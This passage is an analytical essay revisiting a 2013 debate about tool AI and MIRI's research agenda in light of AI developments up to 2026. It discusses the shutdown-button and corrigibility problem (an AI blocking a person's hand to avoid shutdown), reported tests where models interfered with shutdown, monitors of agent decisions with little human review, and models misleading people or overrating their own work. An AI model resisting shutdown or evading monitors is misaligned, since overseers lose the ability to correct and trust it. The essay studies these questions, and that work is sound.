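The first popular chat models were close to oracles, answering a question and then doing nothing until the next one. Developers soon let them search the web, run programs and work through long tasks without supervision. Readers who commented on the reprint of Karnofsky's proposal had predicted this, arguing that agents are faster and more useful. "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," one of them wrote. Karnofsky had considered the related objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, but agents are now an ordinary commercial product.

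Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Typically, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. This nearly reverses Karnofsky's arrangement, in which the software works out a plan and a person carries it out.

People also do not check each step in the way that a driver checks a route on a map. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers see about 50 of them.

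Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, judged in 2023 that Amodei's views on tool AI had aged badly. As Gwern understood them, Amodei had expected neural networks with no particular goals, or goals that were easy to align, which would look up facts in a database and reason about them in transparent logical steps. Another commenter replied that language models had turned out to be fairly oracle-like, since by default they answered questions rather than acting. Gwern answered that nothing inside a language model resembles a database with logic on top. He was right about how the models work, though people at the time did use them the way the commenter described. The commenter also suspected, correctly, that this would change once developers trained the models to plan.

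Gwern's account of Amodei needs correcting, because Steinhardt described the database system and said that Amodei considered it plausible. The system closely resembles research in Steinhardt's laboratory, where his adviser Percy Liang's group turned questions such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" into database queries. Amodei did not dispute the attribution, and MIRI's (2014) summary lists both men as thinking an oracle relatively plausible. But the system Amodei described in his own words had a goal-like process inside it. His description fits today's language models better than the database does, although it leaves out what happens when developers allow them to act.

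### Waiting until AI can help

MIRI's summary also attributes to Steinhardt the view that AI below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI. He drafted the entry, so it presumably reflects what he thought, but the transcript barely supports it. In the passage the summary cites, he argues almost the opposite, that software already assists programmers.

By 2026 the claim looked wrong. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, 凤凰网 reports. "Led" means Claude did most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. The company sampled about 15,000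 tasks from its records and had Claude rate them, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But a tendency by Claude to overrate its own contribution would not alone explain such a steep rise in six months.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. A model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The study compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its lead could be small. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by their final scores, however, progress has not sped up, and the doubling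 time is still 14.6 months.

Steinhardt could answer that a model that beats experts at choosing experiments is no longer below human level. But the model is still below human level in other parts of research, and it already has a large effect on how Anthropic builds AI. In his entry on the same point, Yudkowsky writes that building a very powerful AGI involves the AI optimizing itself. Claude helps people build its successors, which is less than optimizing itself.

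Karnofsky's plan to wait depends on AI that is good at alignment research in particular, and the results are weaker there. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

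*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study across four areas of research, found a similar result. It had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. Both studies treat human judgement as correct, so they would mark a model down for having a better idea than the experts.

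Karnofsky was right that people would learn a lot once they had real systems to experiment on. Features, circuits and training on human preferences all came from such experiments. AI now does useful research too, but Karnofsky had imagined this help coming from a tool whose reasoning people could read, and people mostly cannot read the reasoning of the agents that now provide it.

In the summary, Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to wait. Development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, so they might have no time left to use much better tools once they had them. It was also unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was both extremely helpful with these problems and safe.

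Anthropic now shares the first worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes a company report on AI that improves itself with no limit except computing power. Anthropic describes whether anyone could solve alignment under those conditions as "something we are least certain about". It wants the world to be able to slow or pause development so that alignment research can keep up. Muehlhauser made a similar point in 2013, saying that slower and safer approaches would become available if the whole world agreed to stop building AI.

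The second worry would matter less if people could check the AI's alignment research without trusting the AI. They can do this for some of it, such as experiments with measurable results. But Baig and colleagues point out that many other questions in AI safety, such as how to detect when a model is being deceptive, have no answer that anyone can verify so directly.

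## Who should do the research, and on which problems?

People had to begin safety research long before AI could help with it, and in 2013 hardly anyone was doing it. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that the work needed more people but disagreed about whether ordinary academics could do it. The group also argued about which problems MIRI should give newcomers.

### What academics lacked

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky asks Yudkowsky how he compares with academics. Karnofsky is willing to grant him one advantage, cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem because it is important. He thinks that even brilliant academics pick their problems "somewhat randomly" and then attack them very well. Yudkowsky agrees, but says there are about five other advantages like it.

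The main one Yudkowsky named was self-criticism. Computer security experts learn to attack their own designs, but he almost never saw anyone do this with a theory of Friendly AI. For example, he thought people who studied AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, failed to notice that it would kill its user to hold down its own reward button. As a beginner, he had found the flaw in each of about ten theories of his own and still ended up with one that was "crap".

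Steinhardt replied that at least one academic had the skill, since his adviser yelled at him all the time for not criticizing his own ideas enough. Karnofsky added that a field can have it even when individuals don't, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticize each other's theories. Karnofsky thought people said foolish things about Friendly AI because they didn't take it seriously. He said people get much smarter about a subject once it gains a little credibility.

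Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular. He said they were still debating whether Friendly AI deserved to be a field, so other people's poor thinking about it was not good evidence that Yudkowsky had a rare skill. Amodei asked for an example from any other subject, and Yudkowsky did not give one. Yudkowsky said he was reporting what he saw and had no firm theory of the cause. He also withdrew part of the claim, saying he had not been especially self-critical but had assumed the problem was too hard for his early ideas to be right.

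Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team", whatever Yudkowsky's abilities. He thought it had to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan more if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the suggestion that MIRI avoided academia, since he saw engaging with it as a large part of his job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers like Steinhardt's colleagues, and less with whichever academics would listen.

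The field has since grown. In June 2015 Soares, who had just succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, said that MIRI had three researchers and would add a fourth in August. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Many of these researchers criticize their field's own methods, as Steinhardt did when he helped to show that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people. This supports Karnofsky's view that self-criticism comes with a field. The field's growth is a poorer test of whether academics lacked only cause neutrality, because many early recruits came from effective altruism and may have had other unusual habits of thought.

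### Crisp problems and the Löbian obstacle

Amodei thought MIRI only had to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, because researchers were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky did not expect that to work because, in his experience, he had to solve about 80% of a problem before anyone else would do the last 20%. Steinhardt agreed with Yudkowsky that solving most of a problem first would attract more people, since they could then get a paper with little work.

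The Löbian obstacle was MIRI's best example of such a problem. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it would try to rely on the general principle that any action T proves to be safe is in fact safe.

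A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Löb showed that if T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P", then T can prove P itself. An AI that trusted T completely would accept that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, and from that anything else, including that every action is safe. The AI can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker system than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a possible way out was Christiano's work on probability, which suggested that the problem might come from demanding infinite precision.

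Yudkowsky said at the meeting that he did not think this was a big obstacle to AI, since a future theory might never run into it or somebody might find a simple solution. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", so other people could start work on how an AI reasons about itself. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, but had taken him to mean that the obstacle was real but small, and had not realized that Yudkowsky thought it might never get in the way.

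So MIRI did not mistake a logic puzzle for the main danger. But its agenda is still open to the criticism that a problem chosen because people can work on it may teach them little about the problem that matters. Yudkowsky accepted that possibility and called it "kind of sad but still plausible". Muehlhauser had already seen something similar at MIRI's workshops. In a later conversation, published in MIRI (2014), he says that people could work all day on mathematics very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI. The most useful contributors kept asking how an AI would use the result.

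### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky offered another problem, which was to describe an AI that can rewrite itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt was surprised that nobody had solved this with known techniques. He imagined a program that reads a 0 or a 1 at regular intervals and must halt within 1,000 operations of reading a 1. He could add this rule to any algorithm. Yudkowsky found that uninteresting because the rule belonged to the machine running the AI, and the AI would build a new machine without it as soon as it could.

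Steinhardt then put the rule into the AI's goal, so that the AI would maximize utility on condition that it always halted when it read a 1. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would put its own hand in the way if it saw a person reach for the button. Steinhardt agreed that it would, and Yudkowsky replied, "OK, solve that problem."

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that stacks red blocks and would block the hand of a person trying to shut it down. Suppose it expects to stack 100 blocks if it keeps running and 40 if it is shut down now, and blocking the hand takes as long as stacking one block. It then stacks 99 blocks if it blocks the hand and 40 if it doesn't. Blocking doesn't break Steinhardt's rule, because the rule covers only what the AI does after the program reads a 1, the shutdown signal, and here it never does. Yudkowsky was asking what the AI does to the person who is about to send that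 signal.

Steinhardt agreed that this was an important problem but didn't think it was the right one to work on yet. He thought researchers first needed a sane way for an AI to reason about an environment that contains the AI itself. Yudkowsky also had harder versions of the problem in mind, such as building an AI that protects its button from stray lasers but not from people.

MIRI took the problem further in *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. One approach in the paper was to compensate the AI for being shut down. In the example, it would get credit for 60 extra blocks if someone pressed the button, so it would expect 100 either way. Blocking the hand would then lose it one block and gain it nothing. But it would have no reason to keep the button working. If it could get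 one more block by building a successor without a button, it would do so. Yudkowsky had asked at the start for an AI that would keep the button working, and the paper left the problem unsolved. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down, in some cases after researchers had told them to allow it.

### Starting from today's systems

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser continued the argument on 21 January 2014. According to MIRI's paraphrase, Steinhardt advised working along a sliding scale, from today's systems to those expected in a few decades, instead of thinking very abstractly about what AGI would look like. He thought it was much better to turn one very hard problem into a series of problems of increasing difficulty. But he saw a risk that the easier problems would need work of "an entirely different character" from the harder ones. Muehlhauser expected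 that to be common, because people cannot keep testing, switching off and adjusting an AI that is improving itself.

Steinhardt did not think decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was likely to be relevant. He said MIRI would persuade more researchers by showing them a "next core difficulty" than by telling them that a whole area mattered in the long term. He and Muehlhauser both had hopes for program synthesis, in which software writes programs that provably meet a specification, but the leading AI systems were not built that way.

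*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three colleagues, follows the sliding-scale advice closely. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. It might need more human supervision than anyone has time to give. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory. For each problem, the paper proposes experiments that researchers could run with existing methods.

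MIRI's technical agenda from the same period was about how an ideal agent should make decisions, how it should treat mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. Despite the difference in style, the critics had taken up several of Yudkowsky's worries in a form that people could test. The robot that hides a mess has the same fault as his smile maximizer, and the robot's move to a factory is a small context change.

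*Concrete Problems* has thousands of citations and *Corrigibility* has hundreds. Part of that gap reflects the size of machine learning as a field, but the problems in the 2016 paper did become ordinary research topics at AI companies. MIRI's word "corrigibility" also caught on, more than its mathematics did. Amodei had some reason to feel vindicated about plain English, though his paper also gave readers experiments to do, which is part of what Yudkowsky meant by a crisp problem.

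Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, using outside academics and its own technical advisers. All three critics from 2013 had ties to Open Philanthropy, since Karnofsky headed it and Amodei and Steinhardt were among its technical advisers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's newer work on reasoning under logical uncertainty.

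A large and popular research programme can still do harm. Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened* that recruiting from mainstream machine learning had serious downsides for AI safety. In his view, safety researchers gave up hard scientific questions to fit in, and a small group of them did a huge amount to make AI more capable. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser feared something similar in 2013. One commenter replied to Ngo that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that it isn't clear any feasible approach would have produced a better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress.

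Ngo thinks more highly of MIRI's kind of theory. A logic professor told him that a 2013 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which grew out of a MIRI workshop, belonged in every logic textbook. But another commenter, whose early work contributed to this theory, sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now developing, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

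### MIRI's changes of strategy

When Soares took over MIRI in 2015, he planned "more engagement with the academic mainstream", as the critics had wanted, but kept MIRI working on the same research problems. He hoped to know within five years how to build a Friendly AI given unlimited computing power. He said that at the time, even with such a computer, he could not have written a program that would reliably make as much diamond as possible.

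Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, asked how Soares could tell that MIRI's work was not irrelevant or harmful. Soares answered that he could see things going well only if somebody built an aligned AGI from scratch or the world coordinated on a very large scale, and he found the first slightly more promising. He admitted that MIRI's research would probably bring AGI closer, but he preferred ten years with solid foundations to twenty made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

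MIRI did not find those foundations. In 2017 it started a new programme with much more engineering, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, a change it explained in January 2024. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, the path Soares had ranked slightly lower in 2015. This is still its position in 2026. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes MIRI as trying things nobody else is trying and expecting many of them to fail.

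MIRI thinks most alignment researchers either work on questions that have little to do with the main difficulties or assume those difficulties away. It has not concluded that its critics chose the right problems. Its change of direction shows that it gave up hope of solving its own problems in time, as Karnofsky had predicted, but is much weaker evidence that other people are solving them.

### Persuading powerful people

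MIRI also changed course because officials and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Karnofsky had predicted this in 2013, saying that once people hear a technology could affect national security, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up". He also expected a good deal of cooperation once they recognized the danger.

Yudkowsky was not sure it could be done. He recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard's warning about nuclear chain reactions had reached President Roosevelt in a letter from Einstein, but he thought a modern president would ignore such a letter. Amodei answered that NASA took asteroids seriously and that Barack Obama had put $100 million into a project after hearing from the geneticist George Church. Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are easier to understand than others, and ranked them from easiest to hardest: asteroids, global warming,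 engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three.

He was too pessimistic about that. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same year, the US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

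Cooperation has been harder to get. The Next Web (November 2026), in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", reports that six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. So Karnofsky was right that powerful people would say AI is dangerous, but so far they have agreed to few restraints.

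### Was the plan already a bad one in 2013?

Wei Dai returned to his old argument in late 2025, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He says MIRI's plan of about 2013, to build a Friendly AI that would change the world, was bad for reasons people could have seen at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. MIRI, he argues, was relying on its own controversial philosophy. A small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem, so it would either refuse to switch the AI on, making the project pointless, or switch it on recklessly. Success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. The plan also encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

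Karnofsky raised the objection about a small team in 2012, when he said that even 100 expert checkers would not reassure him, and again at the meeting. He also mentioned cases in which people had agreed not to use a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, which is close to the point about trust. In the transcript, none of the three critics objects that MIRI would gain too much power or start a race.

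Several people disputed Wei Dai's account of the plan. Oliver Habryka, who has spent a lot of time with MIRI's researchers over the past decade, remembered its aims as making technical progress, building a public field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Wei Dai removed the words "take over the world" from his post after talking to Habryka and to Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. But another reply in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes a video, first posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky explains why his organization exists: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The 2013 transcript doesn't fit either account perfectly, because Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI built but did not insist that MIRI build it.

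Steven Byrnes, who was not around at the time and was partly playing devil's advocate, had understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. If so, Wei Dai had to show that something else was better, not just list the plan's faults. Wei Dai proposed delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who would then work on the problem. Byrnes expected extra geniuses to speed up both dangerous AI and safety research, so the world would end up in the same place sooner. He thought existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe.

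Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, to computer security, also supports the objection about small teams. He had held it up as the discipline where people attack their own work. Wei Dai pointed out that cryptographers publish their proofs for the whole research community to attack, and that some "provably secure" systems have still turned out, years later, to rest on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had far less protection against such errors. Habryka answered with an old prediction by Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote about AI risk, that a small team would have the advantage of being able to stop if it could not show its design was safe. MIRI did stop, but it never had a finished design, so nobody found out whether it would have held back from switching one on.
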